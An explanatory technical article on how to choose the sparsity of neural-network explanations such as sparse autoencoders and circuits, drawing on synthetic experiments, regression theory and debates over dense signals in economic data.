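# Choosing how sparse a model's explanations should be when the true mechanism is unknown

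## What is the sparsity of an explanation, and why can it not simply be checked?

An explanation of a neural network's behaviour is sparse if it uses a handful of inputs, features or components, and dense if it uses thousands. Nearly every explanation method has a setting that controls how many parts an explanation may use. The setting goes by many names, but the general term is the sparsity level.

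For example, in *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google. At every layer, the model turns each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a list of 2,304 numbers, called the token's activation. A sparse autoencoder explains an activation by rewriting it as a sum of patterns from a large learned catalogue. One of their autoencoders used 10 patterns per token on average, another 200 and another 2,000.

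At the token "Canada", the first autoencoder explains the activation with about ten patterns, the second with a couple of hundred, and the third with almost as many patterns as the activation has numbers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a model might represent "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" at that token, among other things, but this is an educated guess. Nobody has a list of what Gemma-2-2b actually represents there, so we cannot check the three explanations against one.

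### Features and superposition

These tools rest on a picture of how a model builds its activations. A feature is a property the model represents, such as "this is a country". In the simplest version of the picture each feature has a fixed direction in the space of activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of whichever features are present, each scaled by its strength:

$$x \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

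On any one token, most of the strengths $a_i$ are zero. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers have also found features that need several dimensions.

A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that models fit the extra features in by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Sparsity is what makes this affordable. To read off feature $i$, project the activation onto its direction (of length one):

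$$d_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The second term is interference from the other features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that each product $d_i \cdot d_j$ is small and that most terms vanish because most $a_j$ are zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect of this sparsity in small trained networks. When features were common, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. As features became rarer, it represented more features than it had dimensions.

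Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can have other causes. Even if the hypothesis is right, it implies only that the active features are few relative to the total, which would be true of either 40 or 400 active features out of a million.

### How an autoencoder sets its sparsity

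A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to copy activations by way of a few active units. Its encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list of numbers $z$, one for each unit, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets low values to zero. The units are latents. Each latent has a direction, its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. A latent belongs to the autoencoder and a feature belongs to the model, and nothing guarantees that the two match. In the original design, training minimises

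$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term of the autoencoder's training loss is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' absolute values, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. With a larger $\lambda$, fewer latents stay above zero. The autoencoder's L0 is the average number of latents above zero on one token.

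It may look odd to penalise the size of the latents when their number is what matters. The reason is practical: training follows slopes, and a count has none. Nudging a latent from 0.50 to 0.49 leaves the count where it was. Statisticians made the same substitution in the lasso, a form of linear regression, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, write as

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \; \lVert Y - X\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_k |\beta_k|$$

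$Y$ is the outcome, the columns of $X$ are the candidate variables, each scaled to length one, and $\beta$ holds their coefficients. Ridge regression, an older relative, penalises squares instead:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \; \lVert Y - X\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_k \beta_k^2$$

The difference between the lasso and ridge is easiest to see with a single variable. Suppose regression with no penalty gives a coefficient $b$. Up to a constant, the lasso then minimises $(\beta - b)^2 + \lambda|\beta|$. The solution moves $b$ toward zero by $\lambda/2$, or is exactly zero if $b$ lies between $-\lambda/2$ and $\lambda/2$. Ridge gives $b/(1+\lambda)$, which shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion and never makes a nonzero coefficient exactly zero. With $\lambda = 1$, a coefficient of 3 becomes 2.5 under the lasso and 1.5 under ridge, while a coefficient of 0.4 becomes 0 under the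 lasso and 0.2 under ridge.

Those exact zeros are the lasso's main appeal, but the lasso can also set real effects to zero. Suppose one variable has a coefficient of 3 and a hundred others have coefficients of 0.4 each, all uncorrelated. At $\lambda = 1$, the lasso keeps the first and drops the hundred, even though the hundred together account for more of the variation in the outcome (100 × 0.16 = 16, against 9). An effect spread over many small contributions like this is called a dense signal.

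The subtraction also makes active latents too small, so one that should be 3 comes out as 2.5. SAE researchers call this shrinkage, and much of the later work on SAE design tries to pick the active latents without shrinking them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues removed the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and zeroes the rest, so the researcher sets L0 directly. But every token then gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or "Canada".

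*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed TopK's requirement that every token have the same number of active latents. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest latent values, however they are distributed among the tokens. One autoencoder in the paper used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others, though the very low counts came largely from the marker that opens a text, which carries little information. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), the two methods amount to different prior assumptions about the data. TopK assumes that every token has the same number of active latents, while BatchTopK assumes that the number varies around a fixed mean.

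Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own learned threshold. Their JumpReLU function passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds the threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The penalty, $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$, is proportional to the number of active latents. Because this count has no usable slope, they estimate how the average loss over many tokens changes as a threshold moves. Their formula for that change implies that a threshold settles where dropping the values right at it would add, on average, exactly $\lambda$ to the reconstruction error, which equals the penalty for one active latent.

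A sparsity penalty $\lambda$ is harder to set than a number of active latents, because a value chosen for one model and training setup means little for another. To get JumpReLU autoencoders with roughly 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues used penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B.

### Attributions and circuits

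An input attribution scores each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, by how much it contributed to the output. A basic version for image classifiers measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in each pixel. These scores are usually nonzero for nearly every part of the input, so someone has to set the sparsity level by choosing how many parts to name, such as the top five words or every pixel that scores above a cutoff.

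A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers credit with one behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits. Working backwards from the output, ACDC replaces the signal at each connection with a reference value, usually one recorded on an altered input, and measures how much the model's performance on the task changes. If the change is smaller than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the connection. Faster methods estimate the scores for all connections at once and keep the connections with the highest scores. The sparsity level is $\tau$ in ACDC and the number of connections kept in the faster methods. ACDC carries the same risk as the lasso, since it can remove a hundred connections that each matter slightly less than $\tau$.

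People who quote "the sparsity" of an explanation may mean any of three different counts:

- **Parts active on one input.** For an autoencoder this is L0.
- **Parts in the whole dictionary.** Bussmann and colleagues held L0 at 32 while they varied the dictionary from 3,072 latents to 24,576. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4.
- **Parts shown to a reader.** A web page might list the ten strongest latents on a token where 200 are active.

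An explanation can have a small L0 and still depend on a huge dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly. It would have a latent for each possible activation and would explain nothing. Shortening a list for display is harmless as long as nobody mistakes it for the full list. If an audit covers only the top-scoring tenth of a model's components and connections and finds no deception circuit, Barez and colleagues recommend reporting that none was found among those, not that none exists.

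### Why ordinary tuning fails

Someone building a spam filter can try ten settings and keep the one that best sorts emails the filter has never seen, because people have already labelled those emails. Choosing an explanation's sparsity this way would require knowing the true mechanism. Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the field scores autoencoders on proxies because nobody knows a language model's true features.

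Reconstruction error, the obvious proxy, is not enough on its own to choose L0, because it generally falls as L0 rises. An autoencoder allowed 33 active latents can in principle match one allowed 32 by leaving one unused. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the width of the activation. That width is 2,304 in Gemma-2-2b, so the 2,000-latent explanation of "Canada" is close to that point.

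Error on unseen data is of limited help in choosing the sparsity. In an ordinary regression on a small sample, extra variables eventually fit noise and the error on new data starts to rise, which shows where to stop adding them. An autoencoder trained on a billion tokens has little sampling noise left to fit, so there is no reason to expect the same rise. Minimising L0 instead leads to an empty explanation. Plotting error against L0 shows how much the error falls as L0 increases, but choosing a point on the curve requires other information. The curve can also mislead, because at low L0 an autoencoder can lower its error by mixing several features into one latent.

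The same problem arises even when there is an outcome to predict. Analysts routinely choose the lasso's $\lambda$ by how well the model predicts held-out cases, but Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that the value chosen this way lets in too many variables. Analysts can check predictions against the recorded outcomes, but they have no record of which variables belong in the model.

Other, more demanding proxies test whether a handful of latents can classify text by topic or language, or whether a written description of a latent predicts when it fires. Others check that switching latents off changes only the intended behaviour. Chanin audited six such tests from SAEBench, the standard suite. Two did badly because, at one setting, they gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they trained. Even the most reliable of the six had difficulty distinguishing variants of the same design. Researchers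 can check sparsity directly only on synthetic data, where they plant the features themselves and so know the true L0, the average number of features active per input. However, how closely a language model resembles that data is an open question.

### Two meanings of the right sparsity

"The right sparsity" can mean the level at which an explanation has as many parts as the model's own mechanism, or the level that best serves a stated use. These can be very different. For example, researchers have found a single direction in activation space that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request. An explanation with only that part may be enough for someone who just wants to control refusals. But it may be a badly incomplete account of how the model represents refusal. Barez and colleagues warn that other structures, across several layers and components, may matter too.

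This split exists across the whole field. In the survey's terms, researchers in "ambitious" interpretability seek the complete mechanism, arguing that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures. Researchers in "pragmatic" interpretability seek whatever helps on concrete safety tasks, including methods that don't involve examining the model's internals.

Requiring an explanation to match the mechanism may not determine a single number of parts, even though it sounds like the stricter standard. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained the algorithm such networks learn, Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and Wu and colleagues (2025) found both incomplete. The count also depends on what qualifies as a part, because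 the same circuit has a different size when measured in whole attention heads than in finer pieces. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether explanations of this kind have an objective ground truth at all.

Sparsity is easier to choose when the explanation has a stated use, because the choice can then be tested, for example by checking whether an alarm caught the bad outputs. But the answer holds only for that use. An alarm for one known behaviour can run on a few latents. An auditor who wants to say that a model contains no deceptive mechanism also has to account for the small contributions, which a high sparsity setting removes first.

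## What goes wrong when an explanation is sparser or denser than the mechanism?

L0 can be checked directly in synthetic data but not in language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used synthetic data to test how a wrong L0 affects a dictionary. In their experiments, a low L0 left out the weakest features and also changed the directions of the remaining latents, so they did not describe their features correctly.

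The experimenters use data that exactly fit the simple picture of features, with every feature's direction perpendicular to all the others. They set how often each feature fires and how strongly pairs of features correlate, meaning that they tend to fire together or separately. They can also build the correct autoencoder by hand, setting its latents to the true directions, and compare any trained autoencoder against it. Most of the experiments used BatchTopK, which allows a fractional L0.

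### Slightly too sparse

The smallest experiment had five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, $f_0$, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. At an L0 of 2, the trained autoencoder matched all five features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, to rule out a bad starting point as the cause of any errors. Training still moved the autoencoder away from that dictionary. The latents for the other four features each picked up part of $f_0$, but no part of one another's features.

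With negative correlations, the four latents picked up a negative component of $f_0$. The mixing had the same sign as the correlation, grew with its strength, and was absent at zero correlation. It also grew as L0 fell further below 2. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents resembled the features too little for the measurement to make sense.

The negative case matters because most concepts in language rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of Harry Potter. Strengthening that latent to steer a model would then also push the model away from Harry Potter, and the reverse of a feature's direction may not correspond to any concept.

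### Five, eleven and eighteen latents

The larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions. The most common feature fired on about a third of inputs and the rarest on one in twenty. The features were randomly correlated, and the true L0 was 11. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were correct.

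To find out why training learned the wrong latents at an L0 of 5, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the correct dictionary to the same L0 and compared the two on 100,000 samples. The trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. With about eleven features active and only five latents allowed, the correct dictionary leaves roughly six features out of each reconstruction, while latents that mix correlated features can cover part of what is missing. A researcher who chose between the two dictionaries by reconstruction error at this L0 would therefore reject the correct one.

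The right L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. An autoencoder with 25 latents for the same 50 features did best at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that are active at once. Even at that L0, its latents contained parts of the features it had no room for.

### The two-feature example

The mechanism is easiest to follow in an example with two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that each fire at strength 1. $f_1$ fires alone on 40% of inputs, both fire on 40%, and neither fires on 20%. The autoencoder has two latents of length one but can use only one per input. It has no biases, and its weights are tied, so it encodes and decodes with the same directions. It therefore uses the latent onto which the input has the larger projection, and that projection is the reconstruction.

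Suppose the latents are the true features. The autoencoder then reconstructs inputs with $f_1$ alone perfectly. When both features fire, it can reconstruct only one of them, and the error is 1. This happens with probability 0.4, so the expected error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

Now replace the first latent with a 0.6/0.4 mixture, scaled to length one:

$$l_1 = \frac{0.6 f_1 + 0.4 f_2}{\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.4^2}} \approx 0.83 f_1 + 0.55 f_2$$

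When $f_1$ fires alone, the projection has length 0.83 and the reconstruction is $0.69 f_1 + 0.46 f_2$. This is worse than before because it includes $f_2$, which did not fire. When both fire, the projection has length 1.39 and the reconstruction is $1.15 f_1 + 0.77 f_2$, which is close to right.

| Input | Probability | Squared error, correct latent | Squared error, mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
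| $f_1$ alone | 0.4 | 0 | 0.308 |
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 0.4 | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected error** | | **0.4** | **0.154** |

This trade is worthwhile because two moderate misses add less squared error than one complete miss. The research post *Feature hedging* (2025) gives an exact formula for the best mixture when a single latent has to cover one feature and a second that fires only when the first does. With the probabilities above, the formula reduces to $\alpha^2 + \alpha = 1$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on $f_1$. The best weight is about 0.618, so the 0.6 in the example is nearly optimal.

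The example fixes the second latent at $f_2$, where it is never used. If that latent can move as well, a dictionary with one latent along $f_1$ and the other along $f_1 + f_2$ can reconstruct every input perfectly, using at most one latent for each. This dictionary is also wrong, because neither latent represents $f_2$ alone. It is sparser than the truth, using 0.8 latents per input on average, while the true features have an L0 of 1.2. Matching the true L0 would not rule it out, because an autoencoder allowed 1.2 latents per input could still use this dictionary with no error.

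### How far the proof reaches

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result (Theorem F.2) for a tied TopK autoencoder without biases and any number of perpendicular features. If latent $i$ ever fires on an input where feature $j$ is active but latent $j$ is not among the top $k$, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so some tiny change to it lowers the error.

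The change that works is to tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. Write $m_i$ and $m_j$ for the strengths of the two features. On the inputs where latent $j$ misses the cut, the error in the plane of the two features becomes

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}$$

which at first falls at a rate of $2 m_i m_j$. On other inputs where latent $i$ fires, the tilt does harm, but the harm is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. For a small enough tilt the gain is always larger. In the two-feature example, a tilt of 0.1 lowers the expected error from 0.4 to about 0.325. Training follows slopes, so it leaves the correct dictionary even when it starts there.

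The theorem's condition applies to individual inputs, so it is stricter than a comparison of averages. Five independent features that each fire 40% of the time have a true L0 of 2, but three or more are active on about 32% of inputs. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 2$ would have to drop an active feature on all of those inputs, so by the theorem the correct dictionary would be unstable even though $k$ equals the true L0. BatchTopK can use more latents on inputs with more active features and fewer on the rest, which may be why it recovered the features at an L0 of exactly 2 and 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to carry over to TopK but did not test it separately.

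However, the theorem gets the direction of the mixing wrong. Both strengths are positive whenever both features are active, so in the proof the tilt is always towards the other feature. The theorem therefore predicts positive mixing for any two features that ever fire together, but the experiments showed no mixing for uncorrelated features and negative mixing for anti-correlated ones. According to a remark after the proof, the tilt reverses for anti-correlated features because correlation sets the sign of the average of $m_i m_j$, but this is an average of positive numbers, so it cannot be negative.

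The difference is probably due to the bias, which the trained autoencoders had and the proof leaves out. A decoder bias is a constant that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction, so it works like a latent that is always on. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained autoencoders with a single latent on two features. When the features were independent, the latent matched $f_1$ cleanly and the bias contained $f_2$ at a strength of 0.2, equal to the frequency with which $f_2$ fired.

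A short calculation shows what a bias should do in general. Assume that the latent fires exactly when $f_1$ does. In the direction of $f_2$, the autoencoder can then add a constant $b$ to every reconstruction and a further amount $c$ when the latent fires. Squared error is lowest when these match the averages:

$$b = P(f_2 \mid \text{no } f_1), \qquad c = P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{no } f_1)$$

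The mixing $c$ is positive if the features are positively correlated, negative if they are negatively correlated and zero if they are independent. The theorem predicts that without a bias, $c$ is $P(f_2 \mid f_1)$, which is never negative.

| Relation of $f_2$ to $f_1$ | $P(f_2 \mid f_1)$ | $P(f_2 \mid \text{no } f_1)$ | $c$ without bias | $c$ with bias | Mixing after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
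| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| Fires only with $f_1$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Positive |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Positive, unless the penalty is high |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | Negative |

The calculation with a bias gets every sign right, but the sizes are only approximate because it ignores changes in the encoder. It also describes an autoencoder with too few latents, and nobody has worked out the equivalent for a large enough dictionary with a low L0. The same argument plausibly applies to BatchTopK, because its cutoff is nearly the same for every input. Whether a weak feature falls below the cutoff then depends mostly on its own strength, and the bias can make up for the average loss. The experiments show directly that the correct dictionary does worse than an incorrect one when L0 is too low, but the published proof only partly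 explains why.

### Why too low is worse than too high

An L0 that is too low is also harder to correct than one that is too high. In the 50-feature setting, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two autoencoders, one starting at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2. Both moved to the correct L0 of 11 over the first 25,000 training steps and stayed there for the last 5,000. The autoencoder that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

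Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that the low-L0 mixtures form a local minimum. While L0 is low, particular mixtures reduce the error, so training moves the latents far towards them. By the time the L0 limit rises, small changes to those latents no longer reduce the error enough for training to undo the mixing.

When L0 is too high, the autoencoder has latents to spare, and several different dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly. Suppose again that $f_2$ fires only alongside $f_1$. An autoencoder that may use two latents per input could have one along $f_1 + f_2$ and another along $f_1 - f_2$. It would reconstruct $f_1$ by firing both and $f_1 + f_2$ by firing only the first. This dictionary and the correct one both have zero error, so training may end up at either. But nothing pushes the autoencoder away from the correct latents, which is why many survive at an L0 of 18. Lowering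 the limit on L0 reduces the ambiguity.

When the true L0 is unknown, this favours starting high and lowering L0 during training. A high L0 is still risky, because in these experiments the dictionary got worse the further L0 was from the true value in either direction. The choice of autoencoder design may also help, since JumpReLU autoencoders trained on the same synthetic data with a recipe from Anthropic settled near an L0 of 11 for a wide range of penalties.

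All of this evidence comes from features that each have a single direction and are perpendicular or nearly so. When the five features overlapped slightly, the results were noisier but the pattern of mixing was the same.

### Hedging, absorption and splitting

The mixing at low L0 is one of several related distortions that researchers had already found in autoencoders of the wrong size. These distortions are easiest to tell apart when one feature implies another, as "labrador" implies "dog".

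**Hedging** happens when the dictionary is too narrow to have a latent for each feature. The "dog" latent then takes in some of the "labrador" direction, as in the second row of the table above. A higher sparsity penalty can remove hedging between features that merely correlate, because mixing them makes the latent fire a little more often, which the penalty discourages. It cannot help with "labrador", which never fires without "dog", or with anti-correlated features, because mixing adds no extra firing there. The *Feature hedging* post also tried switching from squared error to its square root late in training. This removed hedging in the simplest synthetic cases, which supports the view that squared error causes it, but made no clear difference on a real language model.

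To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and checked whether the old latents lost components along the directions of the new ones. They found hedging at every width tested, from 128 latents to 65,536, and much more of it at 4,096 and below. L0 had a minor effect by comparison, though hedging increased somewhat at very low values. The test may understate the effect of L0 that the synthetic experiments suggest, because it detects only mixing that extra latents relieve, and mixing caused by a low L0 may remain when the dictionary grows.

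**Absorption** needs a dictionary with room for both a general feature and a more specific one. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and Dulka, 2024) describes latents that seem to stand for a general concept but fail to fire on some of its instances, where a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a "dog" latent might fire on every breed except labradors. The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular and both have strength 1. Separate latents for them would each have a value of 1 on a labrador, for an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent along "dog plus labrador" gives the same reconstruction with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The dictionary $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ from the two-feature example has this form. Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of autoencoders on language models and concluded that changing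 the dictionary size or the sparsity is not enough to fix absorption. So an autoencoder with the right L0 can still have latents that miss some instances of the concepts they seem to represent.

As the dictionary grows, a general latent such as "math" **splits** into narrower ones such as "algebra" and "geometry", and it may disappear altogether.

Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct the activation using only their first few latents, reduce absorption, but those latents act as a narrow autoencoder and so are prone to hedging. In a synthetic example with one general feature and three specific ones, Chanin and colleagues made the two distortions nearly cancel by giving the narrow part a weight of 0.25. They also show that a single weight cannot always do this for every feature at once.

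### Distortions built into the objective

Two analyses from 2026 argue that the objective alone is enough to produce these failures. If they came only from bad training or a poor encoder, better engineering would remove them.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, ignores the encoder and studies the best possible solution under squared error plus an L1 penalty. Under these assumptions, an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only when another latent is firing. For example, it cannot contain both a latent for all dogs and a latent for labradors. Either the "dog" latent splits into breeds, or it comes to mean "dog, but none of the breeds with their own latent". Given enough latents, the splitting continues until every data point can have its own.

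Dorrell tested the rule on an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. On text that resembled the training data, none of the 14 million pairs of latents violated it, but some did on code and on French and German Wikipedia. Because the method would remove nested latents anyway, their absence is not evidence that the model lacks nested concepts.

In Dorrell's version of the loss, the penalty is written as $2\lambda$. The same analysis shows that adding a latent cannot improve an optimal solution once the unexplained part of every activation has length $\lambda$ or less. So a dense signal that stays below that length on every input can remain outside the dictionary, however many latents are available.

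The other analysis, *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, also finds that these failures arise even with unlimited data and before training is considered. Merging (one latent for several features) and splitting follow directly from the objective. Absorption arises sequentially, because once one latent accounts for part of the activations, what remains for the next latent to reconstruct has changed. The same process can lead different random starts to different dictionaries. The paper also shows that recovering a feature's direction does not guarantee recovering when it fires, or vice versa. For example, a "dog" latent with absorption can have exactly the right direction and still fail to fire on labradors. The two kinds of recovery coincide only under particular conditions, such as when single features dominate the events that a latent responds to.

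*C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to the usual loss, which scores each input separately and so doesn't penalize an autoencoder for using one latent for one dog and a different latent for the next. Adding a term that encourages consistent choices across a batch reduced both problems without making reconstruction worse.

But training may not produce the best possible dictionary that the proofs describe. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) tested the predicted outcomes on a known synthetic dictionary with nested features. In 200 training runs, the autoencoders never recovered the full dictionary and never merged features as the theory predicts. Reconstruction was nearly perfect throughout, but only a small fraction of the planted features had a matching latent.

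## How often are true signals dense in other sciences?

Economists and geneticists have to infer how many variables matter, whereas researchers who plant features in synthetic data already know. Geneticists now agree that the genetic signals for traits such as height are dense. Economists have also found dense signals in many datasets, but they disagree about how much that finding depends on the statistical method.

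*Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021) uses six well-known economic datasets, each with many candidate predictors of one outcome, to estimate how many predictors a good forecasting model needs.

### Separating selection from shrinkage

A regression with many predictors can avoid fitting noise either by dropping most of them (selection) or by shrinking all their coefficients. The lasso does both with a single number, $\lambda$, so it may keep few predictors only because the coefficients needed shrinking.

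Giannone and colleagues gave each remedy its own parameter. Their method is Bayesian: it starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. They used a "spike-and-slab" prior, under which each coefficient is

$$\beta_i \sim \begin{cases} N(0, \sigma^2\gamma^2) & \text{with probability } q \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1-q \end{cases}$$

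The spike is the lump of probability at exactly zero, and the slab is the bell curve for nonzero coefficients. The inclusion probability $q$ controls how many predictors matter, and $\gamma$ controls how large their coefficients tend to be relative to the noise $\sigma$. A small $\gamma$ means strong shrinkage.

The prior also has to avoid favouring one remedy over the other. Giannone and colleagues made every value of $q$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. They did the same for the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors explain, which for $k$ standardised predictors is

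$$R^2 = \frac{qk\gamma^2}{qk\gamma^2 + 1}$$

Suppose 100 candidate predictors explain half the variance, so that $qk\gamma^2 = 1$. If $q$ is 0.05, about five predictors matter and $\gamma$ is about 0.45. If $q$ is 1, all 100 matter and $\gamma$ is 0.1. The prior treats a few large effects and many small ones as equally plausible. Without shrinkage, a model with 100 predictors would overfit, and the results would favor small models almost by construction.

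Giannone and colleagues tested whether the spike-and-slab method can recover a known answer by simulating datasets with 200 observations and 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 had real effects. When the predictors explained 25% or 50% of the variance, the estimates of $q$ clustered around the truth. At 5% they clustered near zero, so the method errs towards sparsity when signals are weak. The lasso, with a penalty taken from theory, greatly overestimated the sparsity when all 100 effects were real. The spike-and-slab method can also wrongly indicate a dense signal when a few real predictors correlate strongly with a large group of irrelevant ones that could jointly replace them.

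### Six datasets, one of them sparse

| Dataset | Outcome | Candidate predictors | Observations | Posterior for $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro 1 | Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | Peaks near 0.23 |
| Macro 2 | Economic growth by country, 1960–85 | 60 | 90 | Favours all predictors |
| Finance 1 | US stock market return above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | Peaks at 1 but nearly flat |
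| Finance 2 | Monthly returns of US stocks | 144 | About 1.4 million | Peaks between 0 and 1 |
| Micro 1 | Change in murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Concentrated near 0 |
| Micro 2 | Court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | Favours all predictors |

Only Micro 1 clearly favours a sparse model. Finance 1 is inconclusive because its 68 yearly observations barely moved the posterior from the prior. In Finance 2, which has by far the most data, the sampler never visited a model with fewer than ten predictors.

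In Macro 1, the sampler kept finding models that included about 30 of the 130 candidate indicators (23%), but the indicators differed from model to model, and none was systematically excluded. If only 30 particular indicators mattered, the posterior would include them nearly always and the other 100 almost never, so the 23% figure is not good evidence for moderate sparsity. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (2018), a summary for the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, reports that many different models with about a quarter of the predictors had very similar accuracy.

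This can happen whenever predictors carry overlapping information. Suppose factory orders and factory employment both track the business cycle, and each forecasts production about as well as the other. A method that can keep only one will pick whichever did slightly better in the sample. If that is orders, the result will suggest that orders matter and employment does not, although the data contain almost no evidence for that. There are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose 30 of 130 overlapping indicators, and a great many of these lists may forecast about equally well, but a reader who sees only one published list can't tell that the others exist.

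Giannone and colleagues also forced $q$ to be very small. Some predictors then stood out and others dropped away, even in the datasets that had shown no such pattern before. A researcher who insisted on a short list would therefore have got a cleaner-looking answer because of the restriction. Even in Micro 1, where the data support a short list, the most frequently chosen predictor (income squared) appeared in only 65% of the posterior draws.

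In forecasts of data held back from fitting, averaging over models of all sizes generally beat averaging over models with at most five or ten predictors, except in Micro 1. Picking the single best small model was usually worse still. Variants of the lasso beat the average over all sizes in only a few cases, and only slightly.

All of this concerns prediction, and a dense forecast may have a fairly simple cause. For example, 30 indicators may improve a forecast because each is a noisy measurement of the same recession.

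### Does the density come from the prior?

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, suspected that the bell-shaped slab was producing the dense results. A narrow slab puts most of its probability near zero, so including a useless predictor with a tiny coefficient fits the data about as well as leaving it out, and the method may include it half the time.

Fava and Lopes reran five of the six datasets, leaving out Finance 2, and added two predictors made of random numbers to each. The method included the random predictors 1.6% and 3.9% of the time in Micro 1, between 12% and 21% in Macro 1 and Micro 2, 56% and 55% in Macro 2, and 71% and 48% in Finance 1. So a high inclusion probability is poor evidence that a predictor matters. But the high rates for random predictors are also weak evidence that the method is biased towards density, at least in Finance 1, because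 the prior gives every predictor an average inclusion probability of 50%, and a dataset with almost no information will leave a random predictor near 50%. Fava and Lopes also drew only one pair of random predictors per dataset.

In their second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they replaced the bell curve with a Student-t distribution, whose fatter tails allow a few coefficients to be much larger than the rest. In Micro 2, the original prior had included 106 of the 138 predictors more than half the time, but with the fattest tails they tried, that number fell to 30. In Macro 1, only 7 of 130 were included that often. Giannone and colleagues had reported results similar to their own baseline when they drew the coefficients from a mixture of two bell curves, so only some changes to the slab alter the answer.

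Fava and Lopes compared inclusion probabilities and did not test whether the sparser versions forecast better. They agree with the original paper's practical conclusion that nobody should assume sparsity in an economic dataset without evidence for it. But their results undermine any claim to know the number of relevant predictors. A sample of a few hundred observations can't distinguish a coefficient of zero from a very small one, so the count depends on the prior placed on small coefficients.

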